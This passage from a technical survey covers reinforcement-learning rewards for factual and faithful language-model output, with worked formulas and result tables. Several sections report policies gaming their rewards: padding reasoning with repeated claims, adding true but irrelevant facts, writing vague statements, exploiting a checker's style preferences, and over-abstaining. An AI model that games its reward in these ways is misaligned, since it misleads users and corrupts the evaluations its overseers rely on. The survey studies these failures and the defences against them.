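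Sorting also reduces the classifier's output to a yes or no. Summaries with entailment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both pass the filter. Under RLEF, their log-probabilities are −0.67 and −0.01, so the policy still gains from improving the first. Consistent with this account, sampling at a higher temperature led to more entailed summaries, which Roit and colleagues attribute to the policy exploring further from the references.

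### Adding faithfulness to a mixed reward

RLEF relies on the KL penalty to keep summaries useful. Newer methods often reward other qualities directly. The methods below all train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it needs no value network.

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) train models to summarize conversations between several people. The reward combines similarity to a reference summary, suitable length, and a language-model judge's score for coverage, implied meaning, faithfulness and conciseness. On SAMSum, a dataset of messenger-style chats, adding the judge's score to the other rewards raised the share of supported claims from 0.69 to 0.84 for a Qwen3 model in thinking mode, while ROUGE-2 fell only from 25.0 to 24.1. The share of supported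 claims in the human-written references was 0.75, so similarity to them is a poor guide to faithfulness here too.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, reward a model for giving a correct answer and for supporting it with evidence. In their main task, the model reads an intensive-care patient's record and lists five heart diagnoses, with reasoning for each. A full record is too long for the entailment classifier, and most of it has no bearing on any one diagnosis. The method therefore pairs the patient's main complaint and history with one other section at a time, such as the physical examination or an imaging report. For each pairing, the classifier computes

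score = p(the evidence entails the reasoning) − p(the evidence contradicts it),

and the method keeps the score furthest from zero. Scores of 0.4 and −0.7 give −0.7. But scores of 0.8 and −0.7 give 0.8, so strong support in one section can hide a contradiction in another.

The grounding score for a response is the average over its top three diagnoses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The total reward is

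R = format + correctness + 2 · grounding.

A properly formatted response (1) with two of its top three diagnoses correct (0.67) and a rescaled grounding score of 0.8 receives a reward of 3.27. One with all three correct but a grounding score of 0.1 receives 2.2. The better-supported response therefore receives the higher reward, even though it has one more wrong diagnosis.

Tamo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 patients. They compared it with DPO trained on pairs of answers from eight models, chosen only for grounding. In the table, F1@3 measures how well the top three diagnoses match those in the record. The other columns are percentages.

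| Model and training | F1@3 | Correct and supported | Wrong and contradicted | Supported share of correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 37.0 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 38.7 | 37.9 | 7.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 61.6 | 2.4 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, untrained | 52.2 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B, DPO | 53.1 | 48.5 | 4.4 | 77.7 |
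| Gemma-3-27B, EvidenceRL | 54.9 | 44.4 | 7.0 | 69.0 |

EvidenceRL greatly improved the small Llama model but helped the larger Gemma model less, and on Gemma, DPO produced better-supported diagnoses. Only EvidenceRL rewarded correct answers, so comparing it with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. That reward accounts for all of the small model's gain in accuracy. Without the grounding term, Llama-3.2-3B reached a higher F1@3 (57.5) than with the full method, but its average grounding was 56.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 77.0 for the full method and 45.3 before training.

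Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 173 questions from the US bar examination rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is within the margin of error. But the share of its correct answers with supported reasoning rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

The same classifier supplied the medical reward and measured the results. When Tamo and colleagues used a different classifier, all five trained models still improved, but the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by only 1 to 16 points, compared with nearly 30 for Llama-3.2-3B in the table. They attribute the smaller gains to the second classifier's lack of biomedical training, but some of the original gain may also be specific to the first classifier.

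### Right answers that rest on unsupported steps

Suppose a model is asked whether *Codine* or *Wild City* has the older director. According to the documents, Henri Colpi, who directed *Codine*, was born in 1921, and Ringo Lam, who directed *Wild City*, was born in 1955. The model could write that Colpi was born in 1931 and still answer correctly, because 1931 is also earlier than 1955. Training with a reward based only on the answer would then make the whole response more probable, including the false sentence.

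In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that such errors are common in small reasoning models. They gave news articles and questions to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language-model judge rated 67.4% of the answers faithful to the article, but only 6.0% of the chains of thought free of unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. To find the sentences that mattered to the answer, they deleted sentences one at a time, measured which deletion made the answer least probable, and traced the reasoning back from that sentence. Only 39.1% of chains had no errors in these key sentences.

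An unsupported step can cause a wrong answer to another question. A model that wrongly gives Colpi's birth year as 1931 will also get his age wrong. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported steps in originally correct responses, and the tested model failed 59.5% of the time. This overstates the usual risk, because they generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

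As ordinary GRPO training on correct answers went on, the model's answers became more faithful to the articles, but its chains of thought became less faithful. Two methods, both named FaithRL, try to prevent this decline by treating the steps of a response differently from one another.

### FaithRL with resampled steps

The version by Nie and colleagues splits the chain of thought into sentences and uses a small hallucination detector to compare each one with the document. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, the answer and each supported sentence get +1, and each unsupported sentence gets −1. In the film example, training would make the sentence with the wrong birth year less likely even though the answer was correct.

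When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the method also cuts the response there, keeps the supported sentences before it and has the policy generate a new ending. If the original response receives a reward of −1 and the new one receives +1, the reward for their shared opening averages 0, so training mainly affects the two endings. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new ending received a higher reward 83% of the time.

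Because supported sentences earned a reward, the policy could increase its reward by padding its reasoning. On the question about *Codine* and *Wild City*, one response repeatedly stated who had directed each film. To discourage this, Nie and colleagues deduct 0.2 the first time a supported sentence closely repeats an earlier one, 0.4 the second time and so on, until the repetition earns nothing. They also penalize repeated wording.

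The table shows averages over five sets of questions about supplied documents. A language model judged faithfulness, and F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Faithful answers: untrained | Ordinary GRPO | FaithRL | F1: untrained | Ordinary GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
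| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

For the two Qwen models, FaithRL improved the faithfulness of answers by only one or two points over no training, but it avoided the damage that ordinary GRPO did. The reasoning improved more clearly. In the distilled model's correct responses to questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Resampling was essential, since without it the same model's average faithfulness was 67.2% instead of 79.8%, about the same as before training.

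### FaithRL with filtered updates

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of a faithful step. The step must rest on the facts needed to answer the question, so a true but irrelevant sentence from the documents does not count. They train on MuSiQue-Full, a set of questions that require two to four facts. Some of the questions lack a necessary document, and the correct response to those is to abstain.

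The reward for the final answer depends on how well the starting model does. If it is correct at a rate x₀ and wrong at a rate y₀, a correct response earns +y₀, a wrong one earns −x₀, and abstaining from an answerable question earns 0. Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 54.1% of the MuSiQue-Full test set and wrong on 32.8%. With those rates, attempting an answerable question with a probability p of success is better than abstaining only if

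0.328 · p > 0.541 · (1 − p), or p > 0.62.

A starting model that was right 80% of the time and wrong 10% of the time would need a probability of at least 0.89. A stronger model therefore faces a larger penalty for guessing.

GRPO then determines whether the whole response did better or worse than the group's average, and a larger language model checks each step. In a better response, only the supported steps gain probability. In a worse one, only the unsupported steps lose it. The main differences between the methods, leaving aside resampling and penalties for repetition, are as follows:

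| Step | Ordinary GRPO | FaithRL with resampled steps | FaithRL with filtered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, answer right | Reinforced | Reinforced | Reinforced |
| Unsupported, answer right | Reinforced | Penalized | Left alone |
| Supported, answer wrong | Penalized | Penalized | Left alone |
| Unsupported, answer wrong | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized |

Gui and colleagues tested FaithRL on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. For Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL gave 84.3% correct and 9.8% wrong responses on average, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% for ordinary GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced wrong responses from 14.4% to 7.3%, with almost no change in correct ones (82.8% to 82.4%). During FaithRL training, Qwen's share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement.

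These averages depend on the large number of unanswerable questions. On the answerable questions, FaithRL gave fewer correct answers than ordinary GRPO for both models on all three sets. The largest drop was for Qwen on MuSiQue-Full, from 65.9% to 54.2%, although wrong answers also fell, from 23.5% to 9.1%. FaithRL made up for this by abstaining more often when a document was missing, so it would compare less favorably where the documents nearly always contain the answer.

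The new answer reward and the step filter worked best together. For Qwen, the reward alone cut wrong responses to 8.8% but also lowered correct ones to 79.8%. The filter alone gave 12.0% wrong and 77.8% correct. Checking the steps added about 14% to the computing time of ordinary GRPO. The filter needs a list of the facts each question requires, so developers can train this version only on datasets that include one, whereas the version by Nie and colleagues needs only the document and the correct answer.

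## Reinforcement learning for long answers without a source document

When an assistant answers from memory, a factuality reward needs evidence from a search engine or stored web pages. It also needs to discourage very short answers, because one well-known fact is far easier to get right than fifty facts. Three methods from 2025 train with GRPO and differ mainly in how they turn a checker's findings into a reward.

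### How GRPO compares a group of answers

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of N responses, often four or eight, and each one receives a reward r. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N).

Training makes every token of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage if the other responses to a question about an obscure person scored 0.4, but a negative one if the question was easy and the others scored 0.9.

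Two safeguards keep the policy from changing too quickly. The first is the KL penalty. The second limits how much the policy can learn from one batch of responses. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The token contributes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A)

to the objective, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good response earns nothing extra for becoming more than 1.2 times as probable, so the policy has to write new responses before it can move further.

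Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages the loss over the tokens in each response. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out both steps. The examples below use the simple advantage defined above.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question. The evidence supports the only claim in the first answer, 9 of 10 claims in the second, 28 of 40 in the third and 45 of 50 in the fourth. The table compares three possible rewards, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise.

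| Supported claims | Precision (S/T) | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage | S/(T + 1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +0.125 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | +0.025 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.70 | −0.175 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | +0.025 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.88 | +0.16 |
| Average | 0.875 | | 0.25 | | 0.72 | |

With plain precision or the all-or-nothing reward, the one-claim answer has the largest advantage, so a policy trained repeatedly on such groups will produce shorter and shorter answers. Adding 1 to the denominator gives the one-claim answer the smallest advantage of the four and the longest answer the largest, even though the longest answer contains five unsupported claims.

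The added 1 strongly discourages very short answers but gives only a mild incentive to write very long ones. With no errors, S/(T + 1) is 0.50 for an answer with one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

An answer can score well on both precision and the number of supported claims without addressing the question. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

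Their reward therefore has three parts:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · B.

The first part measures precision and the second measures detail, with a logarithm so that each additional fact adds less. B is 1 if the judge rates the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The starting model is also the judge, which saves computing power. A response that doesn't separate reasoning and answer in the required format gets −1.

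The weights decide how much padding the policy can get away with. In the group above, suppose that the answer with 9 of 10 supported claims stays on topic and wins the comparison, while the one with 45 of 50 wanders off like the Wildes answer and loses. With μ at 0.1, the rewards are:

| Weight on detail (λ) | 9 of 10, on topic | 45 of 50, padded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
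| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

At the highest weight, the padded answer gets the most reward even though it loses the relevance bonus. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set λ to 0 for their main model. Even then, the reward somewhat favors detail because S/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same, as Amatya and colleagues point out.

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally reason before it answers. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions in the style of real chatbot prompts, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of them, the starting model wrote ten answers each, following two handwritten examples of how to recall details, question the doubtful ones and leave out whatever remains uncertain. Fine-tuning on the most precise answer to each question taught the model this format. GRPO then trained the model on the other 4,000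 questions, using live web searches to check four responses to each. Checking claims took 32 Nvidia H100 processors, as many as updating the policy.

The table gives averages over the six sets of open-ended questions on which Meta had found reasoning models less precise. The win rate is the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, that the trained model won against the starting model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
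|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO produced almost the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers to the DPO model's by a wide margin. GRPO generally improved precision without making GPT-4o prefer the starting model. On Factory-Hard, however, the set with the lowest starting precision, GRPO raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, but its answers won only 47.1% of comparisons with the starting model's.

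The better win rate does not come from online training alone, because the DPO pairs were ranked only by precision while GRPO also received the relevance bonus. A second set of GRPO runs helps to separate the two:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
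| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as its only reward, GRPO had a win rate about six points above DPO's. Adding the relevance bonus raised it another eleven points. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept a small detail reward but dropped relevance, precision rose from 67.1% to 74.5% and the win rate fell from 51.8% to 36.9%. Judged by claim counts alone, this model was the best in the table, but its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In the last row, a large detail weight brought back some of the padding despite the relevance bonus, which is consistent with the worked example.

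Training also changed how the model reasoned. Its chains of thought and answers got longer quickly at first, then leveled off in length. Its most common reasoning techniques included summarizing, defining and comparing, whereas models trained on mathematics and code rely more on calculation and backtracking.

Like the reward, the test used VeriScore, but with its original extraction and verification models instead of the Llama model. Some of the gain in precision could therefore reflect what VeriScore counts as a supported claim. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains in a run with a tenth of the published amount of training.

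### Giving zero reward for one contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues, checks each response once for contradictions, without counting or weighting claims. Its reward, called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), is 0 if the checker finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The checker is told not to treat missing information as an error.

Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, were trained on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. GPT-4.1 selected prompts whose answers contained checkable facts. Each training step used eight responses to each of 16 prompts, and a typical run took about 2,000 steps.

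For comparison, they trained the same models with other methods, including GRPO with either a graded VeriScore or a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Long-form hallucination is the percentage of wrong claims in biographies and in answers about other people, places and things. Short-form hallucination is the percentage of wrong answers on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the model is allowed to say it does not know. The last column averages ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval.

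| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

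Training with the quality judge made long answers less factual. In one example, correcting an error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The two factuality rewards, Binary RAR and VeriScore, both greatly reduced wrong claims in long answers, and by similar amounts. But on AlpacaEval, Binary RAR nearly preserved the starting score, while VeriScore lowered it by 12.5 points. VeriScore also lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, from 18.7 to 14.9. It did little harm to mathematics, coding or following exact instructions, so the damage was mostly to ordinary conversation.

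On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5, so the policy had learned to leave out mostly wrong claims. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but the win rate without a correction for length stayed almost the same, at 59.3% compared with 59.4%.

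The large drop in short-form hallucination came mainly from abstention, which earns full reward. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%. But the reported rates imply that the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

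For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR reduced long-form hallucination from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore reduced it to 46.9%. The AlpacaEval scores were closer for this model, at 41.7 before training, 43.0 with Binary RAR and 38.4 with VeriScore.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward does not always shorten answers

In the worked group, an all-or-nothing reward strongly favored the one-claim answer. Binary RAR is more lenient, because an unsupported claim costs nothing unless a retrieved passage contradicts it. The KL penalty also helps, as the formula behind DPO shows. For the policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of a response y is proportional to

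π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Every response that passes has the same reward, so its probability is multiplied by the same factor. If the starting model is twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the ideal policy is too. It gains nothing by shortening an answer that already passes.

Short answers still pass more often. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, a ten-claim answer passes 35% of the time and a fifty-claim answer 0.5%. The passing responses in a group therefore tend to be shorter, so GRPO will make short answers more likely in general.

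Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this happen with a weak KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted the evidence, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers informative. The right value seems to depend on the model and on when training stops, since they list 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. Their rule was to stop a run once the score on any skill test had dropped by more than 10%.

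### Graded or binary rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that graded claim scores encourage reward hacking. A policy can raise its VeriScore by adding true but unrequested facts, or by replacing specific details with general statements that are hard to get wrong. Partial credit also makes the reward sensitive to small changes in wording and to retrieval errors. A binary verdict on the whole answer removes many of these opportunities to exploit the reward.

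A graded reward, though, can still rank the answers when all of them contain errors. Suppose all eight biographies of an obscure person contain at least one contradicted date. Under a binary reward they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if one biography is far better than the rest.

Three intermediate rewards, which Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested, show that making a reward binary is not enough:

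- A binary VeriScore gave 1 if the evidence supported at least half of the claims. It remained sensitive to style, and the model became less useful.
- A graded score for the share of claims without a contradiction avoided penalizing claims on which retrieval had found nothing. The policy responded with correct but less relevant statements.
- A rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10, by the same checker and with the same evidence, led the policy to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

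Binary RAR worked better than all three, which suggests that judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit both help. However, these tests used Binary RAR's own prompts and evidence, and none of the alternatives had a separate reward for relevance.

At first sight the two main experiments contradict each other, since a graded reward kept answers useful at Meta and did clear damage in the Binary RAR study. But the experiments differed in many ways:

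| | Meta | Binary RAR study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to reason | Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model |
| Graded reward | S/(T + 1) plus a relevance bonus | VeriScore, apparently without a relevance bonus |
| Evidence | Live Google searches | Four short passages per claim from stored pages |
| Checker | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
| Form of GRPO | Four responses, advantages not rescaled | Eight responses, advantages divided by the standard deviation |
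| Test of usefulness | Win rate against the starting model on fact-seeking questions | AlpacaEval's varied instructions, corrected for length |

The relevance bonus is probably the most important difference. Meta's models trained without it lost most comparisons with the starting model, and the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval results also fell. In both studies, then, a graded claim score on its own made answers less useful. Neither study compared Binary RAR with Meta's complete reward, so we don't know whether Binary RAR would do better. The VeriScore run was also stopped at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other skills.

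*Only Say What You Know* compares Binary RAR with a graded reward that includes both detail and relevance, training five models with each reward and using the same form of GRPO throughout. The scores below are F1@K averages over five sets of long-form questions, with GPT-5 as the checker. The Llama models were fine-tuned to reason before this training.

| Starting model | Before | Graded reward | Binary RAR |
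|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Results with the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, while the choice of starting model changes them by several points. Both rewards help the Llama models but help the two smaller Qwen models only slightly.

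The gains also differed in kind from those in the original papers. Under both rewards, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% but its precision stayed at about 63%, whereas Meta had raised the precision of a closely related model by 23 points. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision fell slightly with Binary RAR, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had more than doubled it.

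*Only Say What You Know* proposes a different method and uses both rewards only as baselines, so they may have been tuned less than in the original studies. F1@K also does not measure the harm that Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute to graded rewards, because it gives full credit to claims that are true but irrelevant. On present evidence, the choice between graded and binary rewards matters less than whether the training protects relevance, either in the reward itself or through a strong enough KL penalty. How much either reward improves factual precision appears to depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

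### Rewarding a model for what it already knows

A different way to prevent short answers is to list beforehand what the model could have said. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called KLCF that rewards a policy for including facts the base model already knows. (The base model here is the one that has finished pretraining, before any training to follow instructions.) All searching takes place before reinforcement learning begins:

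1. The base model answers each training question eight times, with settings that make the answers vary.
2. A small model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with ten passages from a local copy of Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist for that question.
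5. The supported and refuted claims serve as training data for a small truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim from 0 to 1 without seeing any evidence.

During reinforcement learning, a model compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent, contradicted or missing. This gives two scores:

- Checklist recall = consistent / all items
- Checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

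The checklist can't detect invented claims about things it doesn't cover, so the truthfulness model also scores every claim in the answer, and the average score is the third component of the reward. The best weights in the experiments were ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format and penalize excessive length.

Suppose the checklist has 20 items. One answer is consistent with 14 of them, contradicts 2 and omits 4, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.80. Another answer gets 2 items right, omits the other 18 and has an average truthfulness of 0.95. Ignoring the smaller terms, their rewards are

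¼ · 0.70 + ¼ · 0.875 + ½ · 0.80 ≈ 0.79

¼ · 0.10 + ¼ · 1.00 + ½ · 0.95 = 0.75.

The fuller answer wins, though not by much. With truthfulness as the only reward, the short one would have won.

Li and colleagues varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B, starting from the base model. They also trained it with GRPO and an ordinary FActScore reward. All figures in the table are percentages, and the win rates are against the base model. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

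| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall at 32 | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 35.9 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| KLCF | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

The checklist alone hardly improved accuracy, while the truthfulness model alone made the answers accurate but so sparse that they lost most comparisons. KLCF raised precision by nearly 12 points on LongWiki without lowering recall. The win rates are less impressive than they look, because the comparison was with a base model prompted with only ten examples.

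Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has already been trained to follow instructions, is harder to improve. KLCF raised its FActScore from 61.1% to 65.0% and its precision on LongFact from 78.8% to 80.8%. Recall at 64 rose much more, from 41.2% to 68.6%. For a model of this kind, the main benefit seems to be that its answers include more of the facts it has learned.

A checklist may not be necessary to keep answers from being too short. When Li and colleagues started from a version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a FActScore reward raised precision but left the answers short. Adding the number of claims to this reward increased F1@64 on LongFact from 0.504 to 0.685, close to KLCF's 0.692. KLCF still had a higher win rate on LongFact (79.3% compared with 70.3%), possibly because a list of facts chosen for one question gives no credit for unrelated facts. Other methods also use question-specific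 checklists to keep answers complete.

KLCF's clearest advantage is speed. With the work running in parallel, computing its reward took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore, and needed no searches. Preparing the checklists and truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse them.

The method depends on the base model's knowledge at every stage. A fact can enter the checklist only if it appears in at least one of the eight sampled answers and Wikipedia supports it. Li and colleagues accept that KLCF will not teach a model new facts, since its purpose is to make the model state what it has already learned. The truthfulness model is a weaker point. It scores claims without evidence during training, so it can give a plausible falsehood a high score, and nothing else in the reward would correct the error if the claim falls outside the checklist.

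## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

When a model never learned the answer to a question, its best response is to abstain. Rewarding it for stating what it knows does not help with such questions. Whether it learns to abstain depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing is the best policy however small the chance of success. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong.

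Reinforcement learning also discourages abstention when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. Suppose that GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question and gets one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. Training therefore makes the abstentions less likely, just as it does the wrong answers.

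*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average across four sets of factual questions, the model abstained on 14.8% of questions before training and on none afterward. Right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%.

The problem also appears in mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable problems, according to Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). Adding such problems to the training data and rewarding refusal only on them restored the refusals.

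### The confidence at which answering pays

Let a right answer earn R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns pR + (1 − p)W on average. This is more than A when

p > (A − W) / (R − W).

Wei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use 2, 1 and −1 for the same outcomes. Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so right answers and abstentions both receive 1.

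| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With Binary RAR, the expected reward for abstaining is never lower than for answering, and it is higher unless the model is certain of its answer. Only the KL penalty keeps it answering, which helps explain why the model declined so many PopQA questions.

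A developer can set the confidence threshold for answering by choosing the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of 90% therefore requires a penalty of 9.

### Three outcomes instead of two

TruthRL is ordinary GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.625, so the abstention has a positive advantage. If six answers are right and one is wrong, the average is +0.625 and the abstention has a negative advantage. Training therefore encourages abstention only on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, as the threshold of 1/2 implies.

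Wei and colleagues trained models on the CRAG question set and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. They compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method that labels a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers is right. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | No documents: right | Abstained | Wrong | With documents: right | Abstained | Wrong |
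|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 11.1 | 48.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL reduced the share of questions answered correctly by 6 to 8 percentage points. It reduced the share answered wrongly by 43 points without documents and 29 points with them. Without documents, R-Tuning abstained almost as often as TruthRL but answered far fewer questions correctly, so it was worse at choosing which questions to decline.

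TruthRL's decisions about when to answer also look sensible on particular kinds of question. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", where it is easy to guess, its correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and its wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%.

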